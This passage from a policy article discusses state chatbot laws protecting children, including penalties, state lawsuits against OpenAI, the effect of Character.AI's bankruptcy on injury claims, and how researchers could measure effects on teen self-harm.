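Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and remedies include destroying unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

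Prosecutors in eight states, including Arizona, Nebraska and West Virginia, did not wait for these laws before suing OpenAI. They filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Levy reports that the states rely on ordinary consumer protection law. If they win, new chatbot laws will look less necessary for punishing past harm, though companies would still learn from specific duties what to do in advance.

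These remedies are worth little against a company that cannot pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves people with injury claims to share whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Buyers in such sales usually take the business without its old debts, so families with unpaid claims would have to seek money from the sale proceeds or from other defendants, such as Google. State regulators can generally still seek orders to stop unlawful conduct, but they cannot collect penalties ahead of other creditors. Neither California nor New York requires chatbot companies to carry insurance for injuries to children, which would have helped more than a higher penalty.

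### What to measure

Nobody can yet know whether these laws reduce harm, because their main duties have not taken effect. Research on earlier incidents does not help much either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 media reports of AI incidents and classified the responses to them, but did not examine whether the responses worked.

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number is nearly useless by itself because it could rise if more users are in danger, if detection improves, or if the system makes more mistakes. Companies should also report how many minors use the service, how many alerts they sent to parents, and, for a sample of alerts, whether the parent or a clinician found cause for concern. The audits could supply some of this information, but the first are not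 due until 2029, and the public will see only summaries.

Deaths are the most important outcome for judging these laws, but also the hardest to use. If a state normally has 150 teenage suicides a year, chance alone will often move the total by 12 or more in either direction, so the effect of a law that saved five lives would be undetectable. Emergency visits for self-harm are more common and would give a clearer signal. Researchers could compare monthly visits in California and New York with those in states without such laws, although companies may change their products nationwide, which would make any effect harder to detect.

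A comparison by age might work better. Most of the new protections stop at 18, so if they help, the gap in self-harm between 17- and 18-year-old chatbot users should change after July 2027. Leaving school and home also affects people at 18, but it did so before the law too. The comparison requires a survey, starting before the duties begin, that asks teenagers and young adults how much they use chatbots and whether they have harmed themselves.
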